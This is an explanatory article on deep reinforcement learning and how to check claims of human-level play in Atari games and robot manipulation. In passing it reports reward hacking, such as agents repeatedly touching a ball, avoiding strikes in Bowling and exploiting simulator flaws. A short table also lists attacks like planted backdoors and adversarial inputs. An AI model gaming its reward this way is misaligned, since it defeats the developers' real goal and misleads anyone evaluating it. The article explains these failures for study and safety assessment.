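# How close deep reinforcement learning comes to human control in Atari games, robot manipulation and driving, and what that means for safety

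## How a deep reinforcement learning controller is trained and what can go wrong in it

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. The network picks an action and receives a numerical score for the result, and a training algorithm then adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. Researchers have used the method to play Atari video games, control robot arms and hands, and make driving decisions. In each area, some researchers have reported performance as good as a person's or better.

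Claims of human-level control usually describe average performance. A controller with an excellent average can still fail badly in rare situations, often because of a choice its developers made in training, such as what they rewarded or what their simulator left out. Judging these claims therefore requires knowing how the training works.

### States, actions and rewards

Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021) use a self-driving car to explain the vocabulary of reinforcement learning in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*. The *environment* is the street and everything on it. Its *state* is a set of values that describe the street at one moment, such as the positions of the cars and the colour of the traffic lights. The car can't access the state directly. It only has an *observation*, which is what its sensors pick up and can differ from the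 state if the sensors are imprecise. An *action* is something the car can do, such as turn left, accelerate or slow down. After each action, the car receives a *reward*, a number that is positive if, for example, it got closer to its destination and negative if it hit something.

The *policy* is the function, here a neural network, that maps observations to actions. A single observation often contains too little information for a good decision. One frame of a video game, for example, shows where a ball is but not where it is heading. Developers therefore feed the policy several recent frames or give the network a memory.

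Training aims at the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. In an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the faster route scores higher. The discount factor also sets how far ahead the policy effectively plans, so choosing it for a driving policy is a safety decision. If a controller decides ten times a second and γ is 0.95, its horizon is about two seconds, and a collision ten seconds ahead carries only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of its penalty.

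Finally, the *value function* V(s) is the expected, or average, return from following a policy from state s onwards. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

### Two ways to learn a policy

Q-learning estimates Q and then picks the action with the highest estimate. When states and actions are few enough to list in a table, the learner corrects one entry of the table after every step:

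Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the state that follows, the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there, and the learning rate η sets how far one experience moves the estimate. *Reinforcement Learning* works through a corridor of three cells, in which the only reward, 1, comes from stepping down out of the bottom cell. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9 and η is 1. After the first successful exit, the estimate for "down" in the bottom cell is 1. On the next run the learner steps down from the middle cell into the bottom cell. That step earns nothing, but the best estimate in the new cell is 1, so the entry for the middle cell becomes

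0 + 1 × [ 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 ] = 0.9

One run later, the top cell gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. This is how the reward spreads backwards through the table. Developers prefer a small η when experiences are noisy. With η = 0.1, the same step would have raised the middle cell's estimate only to 0.09.

Camera images produce far too many states for a table, so a neural network has to estimate Q. Because the same network also computes the targets for its own updates, its estimates can grow without limit. The deep Q-network (DQN), known for its 2015 results on Atari games, reduced this instability by training on random samples of stored experience and by computing the targets with a frozen copy of the network that it refreshed only occasionally. Q-learning also tends to overestimate, because the maximum in the formula favours actions whose values are too high by chance. A second network can reduce this bias,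 but a high Q-value is still weak evidence that an action is safe.

The learner also has to try actions that look worse, or it would never discover that some of them are better. Under a common rule, it usually takes the action that looks best, but with a small probability it takes a random one. Whatever the rule, some states come up rarely in training, and the network extrapolates its estimates for them from other states.

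Finding the maximum over all actions is easy for a joystick and awkward for a robot arm whose joints can move at any speed. Policy-gradient methods avoid it by adjusting the policy's parameters θ directly, in the direction that raises the expected return J:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ; θ) ]

The developer runs the policy, records the return that followed each action, and changes the parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. Returns vary widely from run to run, which slows learning, so many versions of this method subtract an estimate of the value function from the return and reinforce only actions that turned out better than expected. Engineers call these *actor-critic* methods, where the policy is the actor and the value estimate is the critic.

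### Learning from a model and learning from people

Q-learning and the policy gradient are both *model-free*, since neither needs to predict what the environment will do next. A *model-based* learner first learns to make such predictions, then uses them to plan. Researchers disagree about which approach needs more data. Demontis and colleagues list a greater need for data as a drawback of building a model. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) write in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that model-based methods tend to need less, and *Reinforcement Learning* also presents them as a way to reduce the large number of trials that model-free methods can require. The second view is more common in robotics. The first makes more sense for traffic, which Demontis and colleagues think may be too complex to model explicitly, and a plan based on a wrong model can fail even if the model needed little data.

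*Imitation learning* needs no reward. Developers record people doing a task and train the policy to output whatever action the person took. This gives sensible behaviour quickly and without dangerous experiments. However, the policy also copies the demonstrators' mistakes, and once a small error carries it into a situation that no demonstrator was in, it has no example to follow and the errors can build up. Reinforcement learning lets a policy practise recovering from its own errors, and it can go beyond what people do. But if rewards are rare, a policy that begins with random moves may never come across one.

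Practical systems often combine the two for this reason. Aljalbout and colleagues describe two examples. Torne and colleagues trained a camera-based robot policy on a mixture of reinforcement learning in simulation and copying of real-world data. For a walking humanoid, Radosavovic and colleagues first trained a "teacher" policy with information that only a simulator can supply. They then trained a "student" policy that had only the observations available to the real robot and learned both from the reward and by copying the teacher. The success of such a mixed system is not evidence for reinforcement learning alone.

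### Training in simulation

Trial and error on a physical robot is slow and can damage the robot or injure people nearby. Most trials therefore happen in a simulator, where graphics processors can run thousands of robots at once. Using a policy trained this way on a physical machine is called *sim-to-real transfer*.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish two gaps. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. The *performance gap* is the difference between a policy's return in the simulator and its return in reality. No one can close the reality gap completely, but the performance gap can still be small if the policy tolerates the differences between the two environments.

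Most robot simulators treat parts as perfectly rigid, simplify contact between objects and assume that motors respond instantly. They rarely model the battery, so a policy may require more force than a half-empty battery can deliver. Simulated people follow preset patterns of movement. Training can make these inaccuracies more harmful, because it searches for high returns and exploiting a flaw in the simulator may be the easiest way to get them. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in simulation by exploiting such flaws and then be dangerous to the people around the real robot.

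The standard remedy is *domain randomisation*. During training, the program draws simulator settings such as textures, lighting, masses, friction, sensor noise and delays at random from wide ranges. The policy has to work across all of them, and *AgentRobustBench* (2026) explains that this variation makes the real environment less likely to lie outside what training covered. Sadeghi and Levine used the idea in 2017 to train a collision-avoidance policy for real-world navigation, according to *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026). Later versions widen the ranges as the policy improves, or set them from real-world measurements.

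In domain randomisation, developers can vary only what the simulator represents. If it doesn't model the battery, they can't vary the battery's behaviour, although random changes in motor strength may cover part of the same effect. It therefore helps to measure how well simulator results predict real ones. Kadian and colleagues proposed testing several policies both in simulation and in the real world, then computing the correlation between the two sets of scores, a method Aljalbout and colleagues recommend. A correlation near 1 means the simulator is a good guide to which policy is better, and one near 0 means it offers little guidance. However, rare failures barely change overall scores, so even a high correlation doesn't show that the simulator predicts them.

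### Where failures enter a controller

The policy is one part of a *controller*, the whole system that acts in the world. Sensors produce an observation. The policy turns it into a command, for example a target speed for each joint, and low-level control turns that command into motor currents. The resulting movement changes the world, and the sensors take a new measurement. Because the parts form a loop, a small error at one moment alters the next observation and can grow.

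Many controllers also have a safety layer that blocks or softens some commands, for example to keep a robot arm from crossing a virtual wall. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that developers commonly build such mechanisms into real robots but leave them out of the simulation, so a policy trained there may not respond properly when the safety layer first intervenes in real use.

Here, *safety* concerns harm that arises without an attacker, and *security* concerns harm that someone causes on purpose. Both kinds of failure can begin at the same five points.

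| Point of entry | Safety: no attacker | Security: an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Developers reward a stand-in for the real goal, and the policy collects the reward without doing the task | Someone falsifies rewards during training, so that the policy learns the attacker's goal |
| Training data | Recordings or simulations lack important situations or get the physics wrong | Someone plants a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present |
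| Sensors | Glare, noise, delay or wear makes the observation differ from the true state | Someone adds an adversarial perturbation, a small, deliberately chosen change to the input that makes the policy act badly |
| Other agents | People and vehicles behave in ways that training never included | Someone trains an opponent whose behaviour alone makes the policy fail |
| Conditions of use | Weather, roads, objects or worn hardware differ from those in training (*distribution shift*) | Someone steers the system into conditions that it handles badly |

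More training on a bad reward only makes the policy better at collecting it. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a football-playing program that earns extra reward for touching the ball. It might learn to touch the ball over and over without trying to win, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Developers can add extra rewards as hints without changing the best policy if the hint for moving from state s to state s′ has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is any score the developer assigns to states. Hints of this form change the total return only by a constant. They do not correct a main goal that the developer has specified wrongly.

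Demontis and colleagues sorted more than 50 papers on attacks and defences. Some attackers in these papers want only to lower the return, while others want to cause a particular state, such as a crash or a traffic jam, or to copy the policy without permission.

The distinction between safety and security also affects what a test can establish. A tester can estimate the rate of accidental failures by sampling ordinary conditions. That estimate does not apply to attacks, because an attacker may be able to deliberately produce a situation that would come up only once in ten million ordinary runs.

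### What a test without failures proves

A controller that completes n test runs without a failure may still have a failure rate above zero. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result called the *rule of three*.

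A robot that succeeds in all 20 grasps could therefore still fail about 15% of the time (the exact bound is 14%, as the approximation is slightly too high for small n). Three hundred runs without a failure lower the bound to 1%. A developer needs about three million runs without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure per million runs. A single failure in n runs raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

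The rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. A thousand runs from the same ten starting positions provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials. Runs without failures in a simulator bound the failure rate only in that simulator, and the real rate can differ because of the reality gap. The bound also applies only to the policy that the developer tested. After retraining, the old runs give no bound for the new policy unless someone can show that the change does not matter. The calculation also assumes that failures occur by chance, so it gives no bound on what an attacker could achieve.

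## Checking a claim of human-level play on Atari

Games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977, became a standard test for reinforcement learning because they vary so much. Pong mostly takes good timing, while the first level of Montezuma's Revenge requires the player to collect keys while visiting at least 15 of its 24 rooms. Software called the Arcade Learning Environment runs more than 60 of the games on an ordinary computer. The policy usually sees the last four screen images, shrunk and converted to greyscale, and chooses among up to 18 combinations of joystick and button. The reward is the points scored in the game.

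Researchers have claimed since 2015 that their *agents* (programs that learn and act) play Atari games at a human level. Anyone checking such a claim needs to know which human the researchers compared the agent with, which games they counted, how long the agent trained and how they averaged its scores. The rules of play, such as the time limit, can also affect the result.

### Which human

Raw scores from different games can't go into one average, because 20 points is nearly perfect in Pong and almost nothing in Seaquest. Researchers therefore use the *human-normalised score*, which Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observations to Events*, define as

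human-normalised score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Random play gets 0 and the human reference gets 1. Some papers multiply by 100 and give percentages.

The usual human reference comes from *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), which presented DQN. A professional games tester practised each game for about two hours, then played about 20 episodes of at most five minutes each. The tester used the same emulator as the agent, without sound, and could not pause or reload a saved game. "Human level" on Atari therefore usually means the level of a skilled player who is new to the game.

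The human reference scores have also changed. Mnih and colleagues listed 20,182 points for the human in Seaquest, while most recent papers use 42,054.7. The same agent gets roughly half the normalised score under the newer value, so a reader comparing two papers should check that both use the same reference table.

Suppose an agent scores 400 points in Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, and 2,000 in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine. With the reference scores that Peng and colleagues list, the calculation is:

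Breakout: (400 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7) = 398.3 / 28.8 ≈ 13.8

Seaquest: (2,000 − 68.4) / (42,054.7 − 68.4) = 1,931.6 / 41,986.3 ≈ 0.05

The mean is 6.9, so a developer could truthfully report an average of almost seven times human level for an agent that plays one of its two games very badly. Breakout dominates the mean because the tester beat random play by only 28.8 points there, so every 29 points the agent gains adds 1 to its normalised score.

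A stronger human changes the picture. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) collected world records and proposed using them as the reference. The record they list for Breakout is 864 points, and their random score is 1.5:

(400 − 1.5) / (864 − 1.5) = 398.5 / 862.5 ≈ 0.46

The same 400 points are nearly 14 times the tester's level and less than half the record holder's.

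### Which games and how much training

Most large studies use 57 games. Studies of fast learning use a subset of 26, and studies of difficult exploration often use a set of ten on which progress has been slow. Results on different sets are not comparable. Developers almost always train a separate network for each game, so "an agent that plays 57 games" usually means one training method that produced 57 networks.

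Training time is easy to misread because papers count it in different units. The console shows 60 frames a second, and the agent normally chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it in between. A budget of 200 million frames is therefore 50 million decisions, or about 39 days of continuous play. Mnih and colleagues described their budget of 200 million frames as 50 million because they counted only the frames on which DQN chose an action.

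| Agent or benchmark | Games | Console frames per game | Time at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 49 | 200 million | 39 days |
| MuZero (2020) | 57 | 20 billion | 11 years |
| Agent57 (2020) | 57 | about 78 billion for the slowest game | 41 years |
| 100,000-step benchmark | 26 | 400,000 | just under 2 hours |
| Wayfarer (2026) | 10 | 200 million | 39 days |

The human tester practised for two hours. Only the 100,000-step benchmark limits the agent to a similar amount of practice. Even there the comparison is uneven, because a person already knows that ladders are for climbing and skulls are dangerous. The amount of practice may not matter to someone who only wants to know how well the finished policy plays, but it matters a great deal to a developer who wants to repeat the method on a physical robot, where 39 days of trial and error would be expensive and 41 years would be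 impossible.

### Which average

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues argued in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that means and medians are unreliable summaries when there are only a few training runs per game. A few huge scores can determine the mean, as in the Breakout example. The median depends only on the middle of the ranking, however good or bad the other results are. The paper recommended two further measures, and many recent papers report all four.

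The *interquartile mean* discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter of the results and averages the rest. The *optimality gap* is the average amount by which results fall short of 1, where a result above 1 counts as no shortfall. Consider eight games with normalised scores of 0, 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 5 and 13:

- The mean is 22.1 / 8 ≈ 2.8.
- The median is (0.8 + 1.2) / 2 = 1.0.
- The interquartile mean is (0.6 + 0.8 + 1.2 + 1.4) / 4 = 1.0.
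- The optimality gap is (1 + 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 8 ≈ 0.31.

Two of the measures put this agent at "human level", although it scores below the human in half the games and no better than random in one. The interquartile mean would stay at 1.0 even if the two worst scores fell to −5, and on 57 games it leaves out roughly the 14 lowest results. Ignoring extreme scores is sensible when comparing learning methods but bad for judging safety, where the worst results matter most. Of the four measures, only the optimality gap prevents success in one game from making up for failure in another, and it is still an average. A table of individual game scores is better evidence than any of the four measures.

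### From DQN to Agent57

Mnih and colleagues tested DQN, which applies Q-learning to screen images, on 49 games with the same network design and settings for each. They counted a game as human-level if DQN reached at least 75% of the human tester's normalised score, a lenient threshold that it met in 29 games. The human-level claim in their title rests on that result. DQN scored far above the tester in Breakout but zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where random moves almost never reach the first key.

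Over the next few years, researchers improved DQN piece by piece. Rainbow, published in 2018, combined six of the improvements. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, two of the most useful were replaying surprising experiences more often and predicting the whole range of possible returns instead of only their average.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) describes MuZero, which learns a model of the game that predicts rewards, the value of a position and promising moves, but not the screen itself. Before each action, a tree search uses those predictions to compare possible sequences of moves. Trained on 20 billion frames per game, MuZero reached a median of about 20 times the tester's level across 57 games. It scored below the tester in six of them, including Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored zero.

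Badia, Piot and colleagues built *Agent57* (2020) for such games. It trains a family of policies that range from strongly exploratory to purely score-seeking, and it gives the exploratory ones extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The policies also use different discount factors, so some give much more weight to distant rewards than others. A separate mechanism tracks which policy is currently doing best and uses it more. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human reference in all 57 games. Its median score was slightly lower than MuZero's, so comparing medians alone would favor MuZero, which failed to beat the human reference in six games.

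### Current results on the standard games

DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, also learns a model and trains its policy on sequences that the model generates. The developers used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including Atari, robot simulations and Minecraft. This matters when checking a claim because tuning the settings separately for each game can raise scores without improving the method.

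Oh et al. (2025) let a program find the learning method itself. People normally write the rule an agent uses to update its policy, but in DiscoRL a second neural network supplies it. Hundreds of agents play in parallel and learn by this rule, and the program then adjusts the rule so that they would have performed better. On the 57 Atari games, the version called Disco57 reached an interquartile mean of 13.86, among the highest results so far.

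Disco57's learning rule came from training on those same 57 games, so the result partly measures performance on the games it was trained on. To address this, Oh and colleagues tested the rule on other environments, including Crafter, NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban, and found that it also worked well there. The interquartile mean of 13.86 also covers only the middle half of the results, so an agent could do very badly in a dozen games without lowering it.

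On the 100,000-step benchmark, the margin over the human is much smaller. Peng and colleagues trained the models in existing model-based agents to also predict which parts of the screen will change noticeably. Their best agent, EASimulus, had an interquartile mean of 1.004, and they describe it as the first model-based method to pass 1. They left out methods that search ahead before each move, as MuZero does, so the claim does not cover those.

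| Agent, 26 games, 100,000 steps | Reported by | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASimulus | Peng and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Simulus | Peng and colleagues | 1.61 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DreamerV3 | Peng and colleagues | 1.15 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

EASimulus beat the human in 12 of the 26 games and lost in 14. Breakout, Boxing and Krull together account for almost half of its mean of 1.82. In Private Eye, it scored 100 points and the human scored 69,571. "Human level after two hours of practice" therefore fairly describes the middle of its results, but is a poor guide to how it would do in a game picked at random.

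Other recent agents are further behind. *NASDAQ* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller method that uses less compute and reported a mean of 0.93 and an interquartile mean of 0.42. The mean alone might make the method look almost as good as the human tester. The paper also reported a mean of 1.25 and a median of 0.49 for DreamerV3, compared with 1.15 and 0.58 in the table above.

Such differences can be very large in a single game. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, Peng and colleagues list 17.1 for a re-implementation of DreamerV3. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) got −5.5 from their own reproduction, close to a published score of −4.0. Their version usually loses, while the one Peng and colleagues tested wins easily, so an algorithm's name is not enough to identify the controller someone tested.

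Lu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a high score requires an accurate model of the game. They trained five model-based agents on Pong, froze each one's learned model, and trained a new policy entirely inside it. Then they tested the new policies in the real game. Simulus's score fell from 20.8 to −11.6, and STORM's fell from 18.7 to −21, the lowest possible. In the sequences the frozen models produced, balls vanished, changed direction in mid-air or bounced wrongly off the paddle. They repeated the test with four of the agents on all 26 games, and for each agent the new policies did worse in at least 22.

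One explanation they offer is that the model only has to be right about situations close to the current policy's behaviour, because fresh experience keeps correcting it during training. Their test of this idea supported it only partly, and they trained each original agent just once. Either way, a developer who wants to use an agent's learned model as a simulator, for example to search for dangerous failures, has to validate the model separately, because the agent's score doesn't show whether the model is accurate.

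### The ten hardest games

Badia and colleagues picked out ten games in which agents had improved much more slowly than in others. Some give no reward until the agent has made a long sequence of correct moves. In others, the consequences of a move appear much later. In October 2026, Lintunen and Machado reported results on these ten games for a new agent called Wayfarer in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*.

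Without using the game score, Wayfarer learns *options*, which are skills that last for several steps, such as crossing a room or descending a ladder. One network learns to describe screens by features that change slowly as the agent plays, so that distant parts of the game have very different values. The agent then practises skills that raise or lower one of these features, which tends to move it from one region to another. Slow changes outside the agent's control, such as passing traffic, could interfere with this process. The network is therefore also trained to predict from two screens which action the agent took, which favours features that the agent can influence.

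Skills shorten the search for rewards. Reaching the first key in Montezuma's Revenge takes about 70 correct decisions if the agent chooses single actions, but only a handful if it chooses between skills. In Private Eye, one learned skill led the agent to an important object that otherwise takes about 600 correct decisions to reach.

The table gives the average scores over the last tenth of training. The right-hand column applies the normalisation formula to them.

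| Game | Random | Human | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer | Wayfarer, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 0 | 1,619 | 1.36 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 20.1 | 1.16 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 33.4 | 33.7 | 1.14 |
| Surround | −10 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 1.01 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 1,829 | 4,187 | 0.88 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 26,287 | 34,418 | 0.49 |
| Beam Rider | 364 | 16,927 | 35,640 | 5,077 | 0.28 |
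| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 5,829 | 1,935 | 0.06 |
| Pitfall! | −229 | 6,464 | −0.1 | −3.1 | 0.03 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −29,961 | −29,709 | −0.99 |

Wayfarer's interquartile mean was 0.65, its median 0.69 and its mean 0.54. The figures in the table give an optimality gap of about 0.52. Lintunen and Machado conclude that Wayfarer outperforms earlier agents that also learn one game at a time without a model, and roughly matches DreamerV3. Wayfarer was tested under harder rules than some of the other agents, since the Rainbow scores come from a version of the games without random disturbances.

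The results for individual games are more informative than the averages. Wayfarer beat the human in four of the ten games. In Skiing, both Wayfarer and DreamerV3 did much worse than random play. No agent in the comparison scored above zero in Pitfall!, a jungle game full of hazards that cost points. Random play loses 229 points there, so an agent that stands still and scores 0 gets 0.03, and Wayfarer's identical 0.03 is therefore not a sign of progress.

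Wayfarer's 0.65 and Disco57's 13.86 were computed on different games, so the large gap between them doesn't mean that Wayfarer is the worse agent. The gap shows that a claim of "superhuman on Atari" depends heavily on how much weight the hard games receive. The interquartile mean over 57 games may give most of the hard games no weight.

The choice of average also affects how large an improvement looks. When Lintunen and Machado compared Wayfarer with a version without options, the full agent was 2.51 times better by the median, 1.44 times by the interquartile mean and 1.21 times by the mean. All three figures come from the same training runs.

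Averages over training runs can also hide failures. DreamerV3's median run in Private Eye scored about 40,000 points, but the mean over all runs was only 26,287, so some runs must have scored far below the median. A developer releases one trained network from a single run, so the evidence for a release should come from that network.

### The objection from world records

Toromanoff and colleagues think the tester is too weak a player to justify the word "superhuman". On the usual scale, the median world record is about 44 times the tester's level, while Rainbow's median was about 2 times. They therefore proposed a benchmark, SABER, which replaces the tester's score in the formula with the world record and fixes the rules of play. World records were available for 58 games.

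By this measure, their improved version of Rainbow had a median score of 3.1%, meaning that in half of the games it covered about 3% or less of the distance from random play to the record. It scored above 100% in only four games, and most games fell into the classes they labelled "poor" (under 10%) or "failing" (under 1%).

Some of the reasons come from how the agents were trained. Many agents of that time capped every reward at 1 point to keep learning stable. In Bowling, a perfect series of strikes brings one large reward, which the cap reduced to 1 point, so the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one. In Bank Heist, it kept collecting a bonus that reappeared until time ran out. Comparing an agent with a weak player can hide such habits, because an agent can beat a beginner while missing most of the available points.

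The tester is still a fair reference for the claim that an agent plays as well as a capable person with a little practice. World records come from specialists who may have spent years on one game and often played for hours to set them. Few people would say that a driver has to match a racing champion to drive at human level. Almost everyone also scores low on the record scale. If the median record is 44 times the tester's level, the tester would score about 2.3% at the median and fall into the "poor" class beside the agent.

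Beating one tester who had practiced for two hours does not show that a policy plays at an expert level, let alone a "superhuman" one, which suggests play better than that of the best humans. Wayfarer scored 1,619 points in Venture, which is 36% above the tester's score but about 4% of the record of 38,900. The comparison with the record is harsh because Wayfarer's episodes were limited to 30 minutes. A report is most useful when it includes both comparisons and identifies the human player.

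SABER also has weaknesses. Its results are from 2019, before MuZero and Agent57, so they do not describe today's best agents. Toromanoff and colleagues trained only once on most games because of the computation required. They had to estimate some records from other information, such as the distance driven in a racing game. In Pong, the record is the maximum score of 21, so no agent can exceed 100%.

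### Sticky actions and time limits

The original Atari games run without randomness in the emulator, so the same actions from the same start always produce the same game. An agent can therefore get a high score by memorising a sequence of button presses without reacting to the screen. Researchers counter this with *sticky actions*, where the emulator repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, usually with a probability of 25%. If the emulator makes this random choice once per decision, a memorised sequence of 70 actions has a 0.75⁷⁰ chance, or about two in a billion, of running without a repeat. A policy that responds to the screen can correct for the disturbance.

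Toromanoff and colleagues measured how stricter rules change a published result. Rainbow's original scores correspond to a median of 4.20% of the world-record scale. When they retrained it with sticky actions, with all 18 actions available and without telling it when it lost a life, the median fell to 2.61%. The drop was almost as large as Rainbow's entire advantage over DQN. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sticky actions, because they changed all the rules at once and also reported average scores during training, where earlier work had often reported the best policy. Sticky actions are also a mild test, and agents with excellent scores may still fail when someone modifies the game slightly or manipulates the screen image.

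An agent's normalised score can be inflated if the agent has more time to play than the human did. In an easy game, a good agent never dies, and its score grows in proportion to its playing time. If the human reference comes from five-minute episodes and the agent plays for 30 minutes, an agent that only matches the human's pace gets a normalised score of about 6. A checker should therefore make sure that both had the same time limit.

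SABER nearly eliminates the time limit, ending an episode only after 100 hours or after five minutes without any reward. The improved Rainbow beat the world record in no games with a five-minute limit, one with a 30-minute limit and four without a limit. The median rose only from 2.6% to 3.1%. More time helps in games an agent has already mastered but does little in games where it can't get past the first obstacle.

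Errors can also make scores too low or too high. In Asterix and a few other games, the emulator subtracts a million points when the score reaches a million, so a nearly perfect agent can appear mediocre. In Atlantis, Toromanoff and colleagues found a published score of 2,311,815 that they consider almost certainly impossible within the stated 30 minutes. The human reference for Atlantis is only 6,840 points above random play, so the normalised score is about 335. That adds 5.9 to a mean over 57 games, enough to make an agent with a normalised score of zero in every other game look almost six times as good as the human.

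## Checking a claim of human-level robot manipulation

Robot manipulation covers grasping, moving and assembling objects. It has no standard score like those in Atari games, because laboratories use different robots and objects and set their own criteria for success. Researchers can call a robot "superhuman" without timing a person on the same task.

### Success, speed, help and novelty

The *success rate* is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. It depends on the time limit, how many retries the robot gets and who decides whether an attempt succeeded.

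*Cycle time* is how long one attempt takes. Researchers usually record demonstrations by *teleoperation*, where a person steers the robot with a joystick or similar device. This is slower and clumsier than working by hand, so a robot can be faster than its teleoperator but much slower than a worker at the same bench. Cycle time is also hard to interpret without the success rate. A robot that needs 10 seconds per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time completes 288 tasks an hour and fails 72 times. A worker who needs 12 seconds and succeeds 99% of the time completes 297 and fails 3 times.

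An *intervention* is when a person takes over from the robot or corrects something. Some papers report the share of time a person is in control, but interventions per hour are more useful for planning staffing. One 36-second takeover an hour and 36 one-second corrections an hour both put a person in control 1% of the time, but the corrections require someone to watch the robot constantly. Success rates recorded while a person was helping don't show how well the robot works alone. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a paper on learning from human corrections, therefore tests its finished policies without interventions.

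It also matters whether the objects, lighting and workplace in the test were new to the policy. Perfect results with the part, fixture and lamps that the developers used in training are weak evidence of how the robot would perform in another factory.

### Training a robot hand in simulation

OpenAI's robot hand is the best-known early case of manipulation learned in simulation. In 2018 the hand learned to turn a block to a requested position, and *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) extended the work to the puzzle. OpenAI trained the policy only in simulation, using domain randomisation that widened automatically as the policy improved. The policy controlled the fingers to carry out face turns chosen by a conventional solving program. Cameras tracked the cube's position, while sensors inside it measured how far each face had turned.

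In ten trials on the real hand, the best policy got through at least half of a difficult sequence of Rubik's Cube moves six times and completed the whole sequence twice. With so few trials, the true rate of complete solutions could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The experiment showed that a policy trained in simulation could control a complicated real hand, but the policy failed more often than most people who can solve the cube would.

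### Learning on the real robot with human corrections

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, skipped the simulator and trained policies directly on robot arms. Their system, HIL-SERL, learns a task as follows:

1. An operator steers the robot to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. A network learns from these to recognise success in camera images, and its verdict serves as the reward.
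2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations of the task.
3. The robot practises. Each training update takes half its data from the human examples and half from the robot's own experience.
4. When the robot gets stuck or is about to do something it can't undo, the operator takes over briefly. The correction joins both sets of data.
5. The operator steps in less and less as the policy improves.

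HIL-SERL uses the human corrections as experience and learns from the reward which actions to keep, whereas an imitation learner would copy even the clumsy corrections. Because the discount factor makes an earlier success worth more, the policy also learns to work faster than the person who taught it.

Luo and colleagues tested each task 100 times. For comparison, they trained imitation policies with the same number of practice runs and a similar amount of human correction.

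| Task | Training time | Success: imitation | Success: HIL-SERL | Cycle time: imitation | Cycle time: HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Pick up and plug in a USB connector | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Fit a car dashboard part with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
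| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

The robot also used a whip to knock a chosen block out of a Jenga tower in all 100 attempts. These results are impressive for a few hours of training on a single graphics card.

Luo and colleagues call their robot's cycle times "super-human", but their results compare these times with those of imitation policies, which learned from people steering a robot. That comparison doesn't establish human-level speed. Someone checking the claim would want to know how long a worker takes to insert the same memory card by hand.

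Several conditions made the tasks easier. The robot began with the memory card already in its gripper, and its starting position varied only within a defined area. When it assembled a whole IKEA shelf, scripted movements connected the three learned steps, and the robot had two attempts at each step. It completed the shelf in all 10 trials, but that is too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 26%.

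The reward network was generally more than 95% accurate, which is good enough for training but not for verifying a claim of 100% success. Testing the finished product is a better check. For example, after the robot had assembled parts of a computer, the team switched the computer on and it started up.

Human help was essential during training. On three tasks that Luo and colleagues examined more closely, reinforcement learning without demonstrations or corrections never succeeded. With demonstrations but no corrections, the policy flipped an object in a pan every time and inserted the memory card 48% of the time, but it never completed the dashboard task. The finished policies worked without help, and in the training runs the team plotted, the share of time under human control fell to zero.

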